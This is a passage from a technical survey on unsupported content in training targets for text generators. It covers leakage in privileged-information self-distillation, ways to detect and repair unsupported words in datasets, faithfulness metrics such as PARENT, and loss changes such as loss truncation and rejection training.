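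Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, tried to discourage such references during training. Their models planned trips and handled customer requests by calling software tools. The hidden material was either a stronger model's successful tool calls, with or without the details, or hints that the trained model had written from those calls. The teacher and student shared parameters, but only the teacher's prompt contained the hidden material.

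They noticed that the teacher and the student differed strongly on a few tokens that refer to this material, such as "hint", and added a penalty for using those tokens often. The penalty barely changed final performance, but that result does not show how often the models would have used such words without it.

Counting explicit references gives only a lower limit on leakage, because a student can use hidden material without mentioning it. *Leaky Students* (2026) applies membership inference to students trained this way. This attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The hidden answer can reach such a student only through the teacher's probabilities. A successful attack would show that information about individual answers had reached the student, but not that the student makes unsupported statements.

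Leakage can also appear as unjustified confidence. Robert and Qader describe several studies in which a teacher that had access to the answer gave less probability to words of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student then used them less. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found the same pressure from all six kinds of reference material they tried. But when they relaxed the loss on these words, the trained students used them about as often as before, so pressure from the teacher does not always explain what the student does.

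### How much the student takes from the solution

In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) tested whether it matters which solution the teacher sees, as it should if students rely on the hidden solution. Qwen3-8B's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6 to 59.5 when the teacher saw the correct solutions, and to 67.6 when it saw solutions to different problems. The improvement therefore did not depend on the content of the correct solution.

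They also measured, for each token, how much the solution changed the teacher's log-probabilities and how much training changed the student's. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. As a control, they repeated the calculation after replacing the problem and solution in the teacher's prompt with those of a different problem.

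In one set of experiments, the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode, which is meant for longer reasoning, while the student did not. The similarity was only 0.05 higher than the control on mathematics and 0.10 higher on science. When neither used thinking mode, it was 0.23 lower than the control on mathematics and 0.38 lower on science. The student's predictions therefore depended little on the correct solution. When the teacher used thinking mode, the dependence was stronger in the two smaller models. Shrestha and Tessier trained only one student per condition and used only Qwen3 models.

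Zhang and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with a different control. They prepared six kinds of reference for each of 5,319 mathematics problems, from the answer alone to a full reasoning trace, and also trained students with a teacher that was given no reference. These students could still learn from the teacher because it used thinking mode, while they wrote their attempts without it. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose by 1.8 points without a reference, by 1.7 with the answer to another problem, and by 2.2 to 3.1 with the six correct references. The best of these, a polished solution, beat training without a reference by 1.3 points, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the six comparisons. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, full traces added 2 points halfway through training.

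These controls suggest that little useful information passes from the solution to the student. They do not rule out that the student learns to cite a missing solution, because it could learn that habit even when the teacher sees a solution to the wrong problem.

### Limiting what the teacher passes on

The simplest fixes suppress the words that reveal the hidden material, as Penaloza and colleagues did with their penalty. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAnchor*, tried something similar with a model that proposes research ideas from summaries of earlier papers. During training, the model also saw a specification based on a real paper that had built on that earlier work. The specification described the role of each earlier paper, the research gap and the criteria for a good proposal. The researchers gave the model a persona meant to keep it from revealing the specification as it wrote.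 They then removed the specification from the input and fine-tuned the model on what it had written. Even with its source hidden, an idea may not follow from the summaries.

Other methods change the teacher's signal. Robert and Qader describe AR-OPD, which uses two teachers. One sees only the first half of the solution, without the answer, and the other sees all of it. The student's target is

$$q = p_{\text{half}} + 0.6\,(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{half}})$$

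If the half-informed teacher gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the fully informed one gives it 0.9, the target is 0.58. Using such targets reduced the number of shortcuts that depended on the hidden answer by more than 20%. Purified OPSD shows a teacher the answer without the problem to estimate the shortcut directly, then removes that part of the signal. DemoPSD ignores the teacher at tokens where its predictions differ too much from the student's, on the assumption that the hidden solution caused the difference.

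Another option is to give the teacher different information. Robert and Qader argue that privileged information is safe when the student can reconstruct it from the information it will have in use. In their example from robotics, one driving program sees the exact layout of the road, and a second learns to imitate it from camera images. This works because the images also show the layout. By the same standard, a plan or hint is safer than a final answer, because the student may be able to work out the plan or hint from the problem. A radiologist's comparison with last month's scan is not safe for a student that sees only the current scan, because the student cannot reconstruct the earlier one.

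## Finding and repairing unsupported targets

People can find unsupported content by comparing each target with its input, as two medical students did for 100 discharge instructions. For larger datasets, researchers usually use programs. They can then delete the unsupported words, rewrite them or label the examples that contain them. They can also leave the targets unchanged and add the missing knowledge to the input.

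### Matching words and testing entailment

The simplest programs look for names, dates and other entities in the target that are not in the input. This catches Silkworm but misses unsupported claims made in ordinary words. According to *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, one filter of this kind kept 66% of XSum's training pairs. If the 76.9% rate from the human audit of XSum holds for the whole dataset, nearly two-thirds of the pairs the filter kept still contain something unsupported.

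The same work combines entity matching with a test of meaning to check summaries of hospital stays against the patient's earlier notes. Entity matching compares diagnoses, drugs and procedures by their medical codes as well as their spelling. The second test uses BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, to measure how closely each summary sentence resembles the most relevant parts of the notes. Only 41% of about a million sentences passed both tests. One sentence, about social workers following a patient after a stillbirth, failed only the second. The notes recorded the stillbirth but not the social workers, and entity matching missed the omission because social workers are not a medical entity.

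Entailment models estimate directly whether the input supports the target. *mFACE* (2022) applies one to XLSum, a collection of news summaries in 45 languages, and counts a summary as entailed if the model assigns entailment a probability above 0.5. The share of entailed summaries ranged from 69% in Japanese to 28% in Punjabi, and was below half in all but three languages. Some of this variation may come from the entailment model, which is probably more accurate in some languages than in others.

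A word list can find many of the mentions of earlier scans in radiology reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, found at least one of 18 keywords in 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports. The most common keyword, "change", is also the least reliable, because it appears in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine", which describe a single image. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) measures the fraction of a report's tokens that belong to expressions referring to earlier scans, and uses a separate list for phrases like "no prior".

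### Comparing a model that sees the input with one that does not

Filippova proposed a method that needs no word list or entailment model. She trained two generators of the same design on WikiBio. One receives the table and the words written so far, while the other, a plain language model, receives only the words. If the plain model predicts the annotator's next word better, the table did not help predict it, and the word may be unsupported.

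Write *q* for the probabilities of the model with the table, *q*₀ for those of the plain model, and *ŷₜ* for the word that the model with the table considers likeliest at position *t*. The score is the fraction of the target's *T* tokens that meet two conditions:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_t \neq y_t \ \text{ and } \ q_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}) > q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

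The first condition excludes words that the model with the table would have chosen anyway. The example below uses a shortened version of the target for Michael Dahlquist, "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm," with probabilities invented for illustration.

| Token | Plain model | Model with the table | Likeliest word with the table | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drummer | 0.002 | 0.85 | drummer | No |
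| in | 0.15 | 0.10 | full stop | Yes |
| the | 0.40 | 0.45 | the | No |
| Seattle | 0.001 | 0.03 | band | No |
| band | 0.30 | 0.35 | band | No |
| Silkworm | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | The | Yes |

The plain model does slightly better on "Silkworm" because it gives a little probability to every possible band, while the other model concentrates its probability on words related to the table. If the other five tokens, including the final full stop, don't count, the score is 2/11, or 0.18.

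This comparison can distinguish unusual wording from unsupported content when loss alone cannot. An annotator's unusual wording of a supported fact may have as high a loss as "Silkworm", but it should be at least slightly more likely with the table than without it.

Filippova also tried a simpler score, the fraction of the target's distinct words that do not appear in the table. In the example, 7 of the 11 tokens are missing from the table, so the score is 0.64. But even the fully supported sentence "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer." scores 0.50, because the table contains no "was", "a" or full stop. One real target described Ozren Nedoklan as "a yugoslav footballer and manager". Its overlap score was high because his table listed neither an occupation nor the word "Yugoslav". But its two-model score was zero, since the names of his clubs and his years as a manager made the occupations easy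 to infer.

However, the two-model score measures whether the input helps to predict a word, and an input can do that without supporting the word. In the example, the method does not flag "Seattle" because the table lists it as Dahlquist's birthplace, although his birthplace does not establish where his band came from. The method should also miss additions that follow a pattern. If a name makes a nationality easier to guess, the model that sees the name will predict the nationality better than the plain model, and the method will treat the nationality as supported.

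### Deleting examples and sentences

Deleting every suspect example is the easiest repair, and it works best when plenty of data remains. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes training only on XSum examples in which every entity named in the summary also appears in the article. On test articles whose reference summaries met the same condition, the model's score for naming the right entities rose from 63.0 to 66.0, with little loss in summary quality. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) combined several automatic checks to filter popular summarization datasets. Models trained on the filtered data improved in nearly all the aspects of quality measured.

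Filtering works less well on small or very noisy datasets. The entailment filter in *mFACE* would leave 557 of the 1,313 training examples in Scottish Gaelic. When Filippova trained a model on the 20% of WikiBio with the lowest overlap scores, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the references, fell from 41.0 to 31.9. The model also became less informative and hardly more accurate, with recall on PARENT, a measure explained below, falling from 42.0 to 37.7 and precision rising only from 75.9 to 76.3.

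Deleting individual sentences keeps more of the data but shortens the targets. For instance, after entailment filtering, over a quarter of the chart summaries were one sentence long.

### Rewriting the targets

Rewriting a target can keep the supported part of a sentence. Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of removing mentions of earlier scans, using 103 reports they had edited by hand as examples. In the first, a classifier picked out suspect sentences and GPT-3 rewrote them. The classifier reduced the estimated cost of processing MIMIC-CXR from $92,000 to $16,560. In the second, a small medical language model marked each word to keep or remove. The small model scored 0.84 and the GPT-3 method 0.56 on whether they removed the same words as the human editors, where 1 is perfect. This comparison probably disadvantages GPT-3, which could lose points for a good paraphrase.

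Applying the cheaper word-removal method to the full dataset reduced the number of keywords from 259,376 to 82,074. Some of the remaining keywords were harmless uses of "change". But deletion also left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", from a sentence saying that these contours of the central chest were unchanged.

A rewriter that sees only the text cannot properly repair a sentence like "Heart size is stable." It means that the heart looks as it did before, but whether the heart is normal or enlarged has to be determined from the image. For a clean test set, Ramesh and colleagues had a radiologist and two medical students edit the reports, with instructions to replace such phrases with the heart's current state.

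They then trained the same report system on the original and edited reports. The system retrieves existing reports or sentences that fit an image, so it can only repeat phrases in its collection. On the clean test set, the system trained on edited reports did better on all three automatic measures, but only by a relative 1% to 6%.

Larger language models can follow more detailed instructions. Luo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B first remove remarks about imaging technique from MIMIC-CXR reports, then remove comparisons and medical history. The prompts asked for minimal changes and gave examples of what to keep. One example turned "improved aeration at the right lung base" into a statement that aeration is present there.

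*RA-RRG* (2025) uses key phrase extraction to generate radiology reports. The word "prior" appeared in 0.98% of its reports, compared with 7.70% and 24.31% for two models trained on sentences that refer to earlier studies.

Hospital summaries need more than a few deletions, since well over half of their sentences are unsupported. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* describes how to train a rewriter without any human-edited examples:

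1. A language model takes a supported sentence and corrupts it by replacing medical terms and filling in deleted passages with its own words.
2. The rewriter receives the corrupted sentence and the relevant notes, and learns to restore the original. Its loss also penalizes unsupported versions.
3. For each unsupported sentence in the real data, the rewriter produces ten candidates that copy different amounts from the notes.
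4. A program chooses the best candidate, mainly by how closely it matches the notes.

One original sentence says a patient was coughing frequently and received two cough medicines. The notes mention the cough but not the medicines. The rewritten sentence keeps the cough and adds that the patient was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support that the notes mention. The rewriter therefore changes what the summary covers as well as removing unsupported claims.

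### Labelling each example

Filippova's remedy keeps every example unchanged. She divided the WikiBio targets into five equal groups by score and prefixed each input with its group's label. During training, the model can learn to associate the noisiest group's label with additions and the cleanest group's label with few or none. When the model is in use, every input gets the cleanest group's label.

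Three people rated the output for each of 200 tables. They counted non-expert background knowledge as support:

| Training | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Labels from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Labels from the two-model score | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The two-model labels made the output more faithful without reducing the number of facts it covered. The overlap labels produced more fully faithful sentences but covered slightly less of the table, perhaps because the overlap score also penalizes paraphrase. Filippova considered whether labelling just makes sentences shorter, and pointed out that simple templates would also be short and faithful; it is harder to be faithful while keeping the coverage.

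But labelling depends on having a reasonably clean group. The hospital-summary researchers tested it against filtering and rewriting, with one design of summarizer throughout:

| Training summaries | Unsupported entities in outputs | Output sentences entailed | Supported reference entities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Labelled | 36.5% | 51.5% | 49.0% |
| Filtered | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
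| Unsupported sentences replaced with sentences from the notes | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten, closest to the notes | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten, with more rewording | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Labelling had almost no effect on unsupported entities. This dataset has so few clean summaries that even the cleanest label probably teaches the model to add unsupported information. Rewriting did best, but the sentences to rewrite were selected with the same kind of matching that was used to measure unsupported entities.

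A clinician then rated summaries of ten hospital stays from three of the models on a scale of 1 to 5. Consistency with the notes averaged 1.5 for the original data, 3.2 for the filtered data and 3.5 for the version with more rewording. Fluency fell from 3.9 to 3.3 with filtering but was 4.0 with rewriting. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7 with rewriting, plausibly because the rewriter treats each sentence separately. With one rater and ten cases, only the improvement in consistency is large enough to take seriously.

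### Supplying the missing input

Adding what the annotator knew to the input makes the original text a legitimate target. The clearest case is radiology, because hospitals keep earlier scans. The model described earlier, which was trained with earlier scans and other context, mentioned changes over time less often when it had to write without them. *MAIRA-2* (2024) reports the same effect in a different model. That model mentioned comparisons in close to 75% of reports when it was trained without earlier studies, about the rate in the dataset, but mentioned far fewer when it was trained with earlier studies and the input lacked them.

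The added input also makes the reports more accurate. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, it raised MedGemma-4B's score for clinical content on the main test set from 40.2 to 43.4 for findings and from 52.7 to 57.1 for conclusions. Only part of this gain came from earlier scans. When the researchers added the types of context one after another, the earlier scans and the note on comparisons, added last, contributed 0.3 points for findings and 1.2 for conclusions. Extra views of the chest contributed 1.3 and 1.7.

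A model may still use the extra material badly. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found that GPT-5 and MedGemma barely outperformed a program that copied the patient's previous report when writing follow-up reports, while a model trained for the task outperformed it by more. *TALON* (2026) warns that more history doesn't always help, because an earlier scan can be relevant to one conclusion but not another.

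The main obstacle is that the material often no longer exists or was never recorded. Luo and colleagues agreed that including enough information should solve the problem, but they edited the reports instead because most open datasets do not include everything the radiologist knew. If a Wikipedia editor happened to know Dahlquist's band, there may be no document to add.

### Changing the annotators' task

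Dataset builders can also prevent the problem by giving annotators a different job. For the table dataset ToTTo, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, paired Wikipedia tables with sentences that seemed to describe them. They did not ask annotators to write new sentences, which tend to be monotonous, but to revise the existing ones in steps:

1. Highlight the table cells that support the sentence, and discard the pair if there are none.
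2. Delete every phrase that the table does not support.
3. Replace a pronoun or other unclear subject with a name.
4. Correct the grammar, which a second group of annotators then checked.

In one sentence, an athlete was selected for the 1995 World Championships after winning a German under-23 title. The annotator removed the title, which was not in the table, and replaced "she" with "Gabriele Becker". Of the original sentences, 69.7% had some support in their table. Annotators deleted text from 85.3% of those, which shortened the average sentence from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. Restoring names and correcting grammar then raised the average to 17.4.

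Much of the removed information was interesting. A sentence about the runner Webb originally said that he had failed to qualify for the Beijing Olympics. The revised version gives only his fifth-place finish in the trials and his time.

The result is much cleaner than WikiBio, but 12 of 100 sampled final sentences still required background information. Human judges rated one reference sentence per example as if it were a model's output and found 93.6% fully faithful. The two best models trained on the data reached only 76.2% and 73.6%, so clean targets did not make these 2020 models reliable. Parikh and colleagues did not train the same models on the unrevised sentences, so their results don't show how much the revision helped.

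The highlighting step can also introduce gaps, because the model receives only the highlighted cells. In one table of election results, an annotator had highlighted Eleanor Holmes Norton's name and her opponent's name, party and 7.54% of the vote, but not Norton's 90%. Llama 2 13B wrote that Norton had won with 7.54% and that her opponent had received 22.38%. When given the missing cells as well, it reported both figures correctly. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, corrected 210 inputs about politics and reduced factual errors by 62% and 57% in two sizes of T5. On 40 of the harder cases, errors fell by 52% in Llama 2 7B and 76% in the 13B version. They had chosen inputs that led to errors. They also reorganized confusing tables, so adding missing cells accounts for only some of the improvement.

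### Scores that penalize the repair

A repaired model can score worse when the test references still contain unsupported content, because BLEU and ROUGE, the standard automatic scores, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference. An output that adds a band to Dahlquist's sentence gets credit for matching "in the" and "band" even if it names the wrong band.

Filippova's results show how misleading BLEU can be about faithfulness. Her labels raised the share of faithful sentences from 51% to 66% or 76%, while BLEU fell from 41.0 to about 36. An earlier model had the highest BLEU score in the comparison, 45.4, but the lowest share of faithful sentences, 41%. Cao and colleagues found a similar conflict on XSum. As the proportion of noisy examples rose in training sets of a fixed size, the summaries contained fewer factual entities but seemed to achieve higher ROUGE scores.

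Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT to compare an output with both the table and the reference. It estimates the probability *w(g)* that the table supports each n-gram *g*, a sequence of one to four words. In the simplest version, *w(g)* is the share of the n-gram's words that occur in the table, so "from Seattle" gets 0.5 and "Grateful Dead" gets 0.

Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that are correct. An n-gram earns full credit if it is in the reference, and otherwise earns *w(g)*. For n-grams of length *n* in an output *G* with reference *R*, this gives

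$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G_n} \big[\Pr(g \in R_n) + \Pr(g \notin R_n)\, w(g)\big]\, \#_G(g)}{\sum_{g \in G_n} \#_G(g)}$$

where #*_G*(*g*) is the number of times *g* occurs in the output. An output can therefore earn credit for a fact from the table that the annotator left out.

Recall has two parts. The first, *E_r(R)*, is the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains, with each weighted by *w(g)*. "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so an output loses nothing by omitting it. The second, *E_r(T)*, measures how much of the table the output covers. PARENT multiplies them:

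$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\, E_r(T)^{\lambda}$$

The weight λ is larger when the reference covers little of the table. The final score combines precision and recall. Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the effect with three invented sentences about Dahlquist, which are identical up to "drummer":

| Ending | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
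| "drummer" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first, and ROUGE ranks it above the most informative true one. PARENT puts it last.

They also compared the scores with human preferences on WikiBio. Among 13 versions of one model, the correlation was 0.76 for PARENT, 0.41 for BLEU and −0.59 for ROUGE, so choosing a version by ROUGE would tend to favor a worse one. For individual pairs of sentences, though, PARENT matched people's preferences only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU.

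PARENT still gives full credit for "Silkworm" in an output, because the word is in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues considered such a match very unlikely, which was reasonable in 2019 but is less reasonable for current language models. The combined score can also hide a gain in faithfulness. In Filippova's experiment, labelling raised precision from 75.9 to 78.5 or 79.5, but recall fell and the combined score did not improve.

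### Additions worth keeping

All these repairs treat an addition as a fault, even if it is true and useful. Whether that is right depends on the generator's purpose. People who turn a database into text usually want the text to match the database. A doctor who asks for a report on a follow-up scan wants to know what has changed, so a model trained on reports without comparisons would be faithful but would not give the doctor this information.

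It is harder to decide what to remove from news summaries. Cao and colleagues point out that a word-overlap check flags many true additions as errors, so a filter based on one would discard helpful background along with invented details. But if the true additions stay in the targets, the model can't learn from the training loss which details it can safely supply for a new article. If readers want the background, it is safer to put a source for it in the input. The original sentence about Dahlquist would need no repair if his table had one more row naming his band.

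## Changing the loss to discount unsupported words

Filtering, rewriting and labelling all depend on finding the unsupported words first. Another approach keeps the dataset unchanged and changes the loss, so that words to which the model assigns a very low probability have less influence on training. This adds little computation, because the training program calculates those probabilities anyway, and it has reduced hallucination in several experiments. But a low probability is only indirect evidence that the input doesn't support a word, and the results vary widely between datasets.

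### The price of ruling something out

Suppose that only 5% of the annotators' headlines end with a weekday. A model that never adds one can match the other 95% perfectly, but giving the rest zero probability makes its average loss infinite. Total variation distance treats the same mismatch more mildly. If *p* is the distribution of the annotators' texts and *q* is the model's, the distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|p(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x)\big|$$

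The total variation distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds 1. For the model without weekdays, it is only 0.05. Kang and Hashimoto favour this measure because it reflects how easily a judge could tell the model's texts from the annotators'. If a text were equally likely to come from either, the best possible judge would identify its source with probability (1 + 0.05)/2, or 52.5%.

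Both measures are lowest when the model copies the annotators exactly, including their unsupported additions. They lead to different results when the model can't fit all the data. Kang and Hashimoto show this by fitting a single bell curve to numbers that form two clusters, one valid and one noise. Minimizing the ordinary loss stretches the curve over both clusters and puts its peak between them, where there is little data, while minimizing total variation keeps the curve on the valid cluster.

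Total variation is hard to minimize directly for text because no one knows the annotators' true probabilities. Kang and Hashimoto therefore keep the ordinary loss but ignore the examples where it is highest.

### Loss truncation

Their method, loss truncation, works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data with the ordinary loss. At the start of training, valid examples have high losses too, so discarding examples by loss would be premature. On the Gigaword headlines, this phase lasted 100,000 updates.
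2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that a chosen fraction *c* of them exceed. Update the cutoff every 10,000 examples.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the cutoff, so that it no longer changes the parameters. This phase lasted another 100,000 updates.

In the invented dataset where 60% of headlines name a day, those headlines have a loss of 2.12 at the end, and the others have a loss of 0.92. With *c* = 0.6, the program would ignore every headline with a day, and the model would learn to stop before "on". With *c* = 0.3, half of those headlines would still count, and the model would add a day 43% of the time.

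The justification starts from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

This limit is useless if the model gives some target zero probability, because the divergence is then infinite. Kang and Hashimoto replace *p* with *p*ₜ, the distribution that remains after removing a fraction *c* of the data, and prove that

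$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q) + 2c + c^2$$

If *c* is small, a model that closely fits the remaining data can't be too far from the annotators overall. For the model that never adds a weekday, with *c* = 0.05, the limit on this distance is 0.32, and the true distance is 0.05.

However, Kang and Hashimoto set *c* to 0.6 for Gigaword, so by their definition of *c*, the last two terms add up to 1.56. The squared distance can never exceed 1, so the inequality holds for any model and guarantees nothing. An intermediate step in their proof gives a tighter limit, √(*D*ₖₗ/2) + *c*, which can still be informative at 0.6. Neither version concerns faithfulness, because both hold no matter which examples the program removes.

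For the human ratings of factual accuracy, Kang and Hashimoto added a selection step. The truncated model generated many headlines for each article, and a program picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Two crowd workers rated the headlines for each of 312 articles, in the same ratings that favoured beam search over random sampling. The selected headlines averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for beam search from the ordinary model. About a third of the human headlines need facts that the input lacks, which makes it less remarkable that the selected headlines scored higher.

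These ratings don't isolate the effect of truncation, because the workers did not rate the truncated model without the selection step or the ordinary model with it. The selection step favours safe, similar headlines, and a measure of diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.12 when Kang and Hashimoto added it. A separate score, based on how typical the headlines seemed to people, compares random samples from both models. It rose from 0.58 to 0.70 with truncation alone, but a headline can seem typical without being faithful.

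### Dropping single tokens

Whole-example truncation keeps or ignores an entire summary, even if it is mostly supported and contains only one wrong name. Goyal and colleagues instead applied the cutoff to individual tokens. They trained BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, then ignored the half of the tokens with the highest loss for another 5,000. In the summary about the rugby player Jack Lam, this removed "Jack", "Championship" and "2018", none of which the article supports.

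An automatic classifier found fewer sentences with errors after token-level truncation than after ordinary training, while the amount of rewording and the word overlap with the references stayed about the same. Truncating whole summaries did not help. Goyal and colleagues present these results in a chart, without exact figures. They suggest that truncating whole summaries did not help because three or four wrong words in a summary of twenty have too little effect on its average loss. Similarly, *BALTO* (2026) found that hallucinated tokens made up an average of only 2.77% of each response when Qwen3-8B answered financial questions.

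But the advantage of single tokens did not hold up in a later comparison. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested both kinds of truncation on 3,000 XSum articles, using the same classifier for sentences and another for entities:

| Training | Sentences classed as faithful | Entities classed as false | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 17.2% | 45.1 |
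| Half of summaries ignored | 37.5% | 16.4% | 43.7 |
| Half of tokens ignored | 36.6% | 17.8% | 42.2 |
| 70% of summaries ignored | 38.8% | 15.9% | 42.7 |
| 70% of tokens ignored | 41.7% | 19.9% | 35.5 |

Whole-summary truncation did slightly better on all three measures when it ignored half of the data. Ignoring 70% of the tokens made more sentences faithful but also produced more false entities and much less overlap with the references.

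The weekday headlines suggest why dropping tokens can fail. The day has a loss of 1.61, so the program might ignore it, but "on" has a loss of only 0.51 and would still count. The model would keep learning to write "on" and would then have to follow it with a day. Cao and colleagues point out that ignoring a token doesn't teach the model what to write in its place.

### Ranking examples by their names and numbers

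Flores and Cohan returned to ignoring whole examples but changed how they ranked them. Since ordinary words dominate a target's total loss, they added up the loss on entity tokens only and ignored the examples with the highest sums. They compared this with two ways of cleaning the data before training, which were to drop every sentence that contains an unsupported entity, or to drop the whole example. The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one entity missing from the input:

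| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Entity-based truncation | Sentences dropped | Examples dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

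Entity-based truncation did best on Cochrane and ASSET, but ordinary loss truncation beat it on the other three datasets. On Cochrane, however, ROUGE fell from 44.7 with ordinary fine-tuning to 37.6 with ordinary loss truncation and 21.8 with the entity-based version. QuestEval, an automatic measure based on questions about a summary's content, fell from 0.546 to 0.523 and 0.446 respectively. One sample output from the entity-based model avoided the invented date found in other models' summaries, but contained the garbled term "amnioticinfusion".

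A possible reason is that the score is a sum. A target with many names and numbers can exceed the cutoff even if the input supports them all, so the model trains mostly on targets with few. It may then write fewer entities, supported or not, which would lower both the hallucination rate and the overlap with the references.

On XSum, no method reduced the rate by more than eight points. Flores and Cohan's starting model had already been trained on this dataset, including the suspect examples that were later dropped. XSum summaries are single sentences, so dropping a sentence is practically the same as dropping the example. The two versions kept 110,754 and 110,745 examples, yet their rates differed by 0.7 points, which hints at how much results vary by chance.

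Truncation is also less effective when most targets are unsupported. If the human audit's figure of 76.9% holds for all of XSum, ignoring a fifth of the summaries would leave about 71% of the rest unsupported, even if every ignored summary were unsupported.

Cleaning the data was most effective on CNN/DailyMail, where dropping sentences cut the rate from 68.1% to 32.0% and raised ROUGE from 29.9 to 34.5. Some of the drop in the rate may come from shorter targets. On Cochrane, dropping whole examples left only 245 of 3,568, and ROUGE fell to 31.9.

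### Learning to reject a word

Instead of ignoring difficult words, Cao and colleagues gave the model a way to decline to predict them. They added a rejection option to its vocabulary. If *r* is the probability of rejection and *p* the probability of the annotator's token, the loss at that position is

$$L = -(1-r)\log\frac{p}{1-r} - \alpha \log(1-r)$$

The first term shrinks as *r* rises, so rejecting reduces the loss from a hard prediction. The second term grows with *r*, which keeps the model from rejecting everything. Cao and colleagues trained with the ordinary loss at first, then applied this one to entity tokens only.

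The model has to choose *r* before it sees the annotator's word, so the best *r* depends on *H*, the expected loss at that position without rejection. The best *r* is 1 − *α*/*H* when *H* is greater than *α*, and 0 otherwise. For the weekday, *H* is 1.61, so with *α* = 1 the best *r* is 0.38. Each day then has a probability of only about 0.12, so rejection is the most likely option.

During beam search, a penalty lowers the score of any candidate summary with high rejection probabilities. The model never outputs a rejection itself. One XSum article describes a new cancer research centre in Manchester without giving the amount of its funding. The ordinary model's six best candidates gave six different amounts, from £1.2m to £5m. With rejection and the penalty, the model's summary reported only that details of the centre had been revealed.

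Rejection training raised the share of sentences classed as faithful from 34.6% to 39.1% and lowered the share of false entities from 17.2% to 13.5%, with no loss of ROUGE. A strong penalty during beam search brought these figures to 43.4% and 10.8%, but ROUGE fell to 41.4. The summaries also copied less from the article, so copying does not explain the improvement. In a human comparison on 150 articles, people preferred a moderate version of the method in 39.3% of cases and ordinary training in 23.3%. The figures were 32.0% and 26.0% when the method was compared with token-level truncation, a difference that could be due to chance.

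### Preferring the target to a corrupted version

SCOPE, the method of Duong and colleagues, trains a model to prefer the annotator's text to a version with invented content. They first fine-tune a language model on half of the data. For each input in the other half, they then generate a corrupted text one token at a time. Each token comes either from the fine-tuned model, which is given the input, or from the original pretrained model, which is given only the words so far. The pretrained model supplies roughly half of the tokens, so the result is fluent but departs from the input.

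Training continues with a preference loss. If *y* is the annotator's text, *y*⁻ the corrupted one, *q*₀ the model after the first stage and *q* the model in training, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{q_0(y \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{q(y^- \mid x)}{q_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how far the model may move from *q*₀. The loss falls as the annotator's text gains probability relative to the corrupted one.

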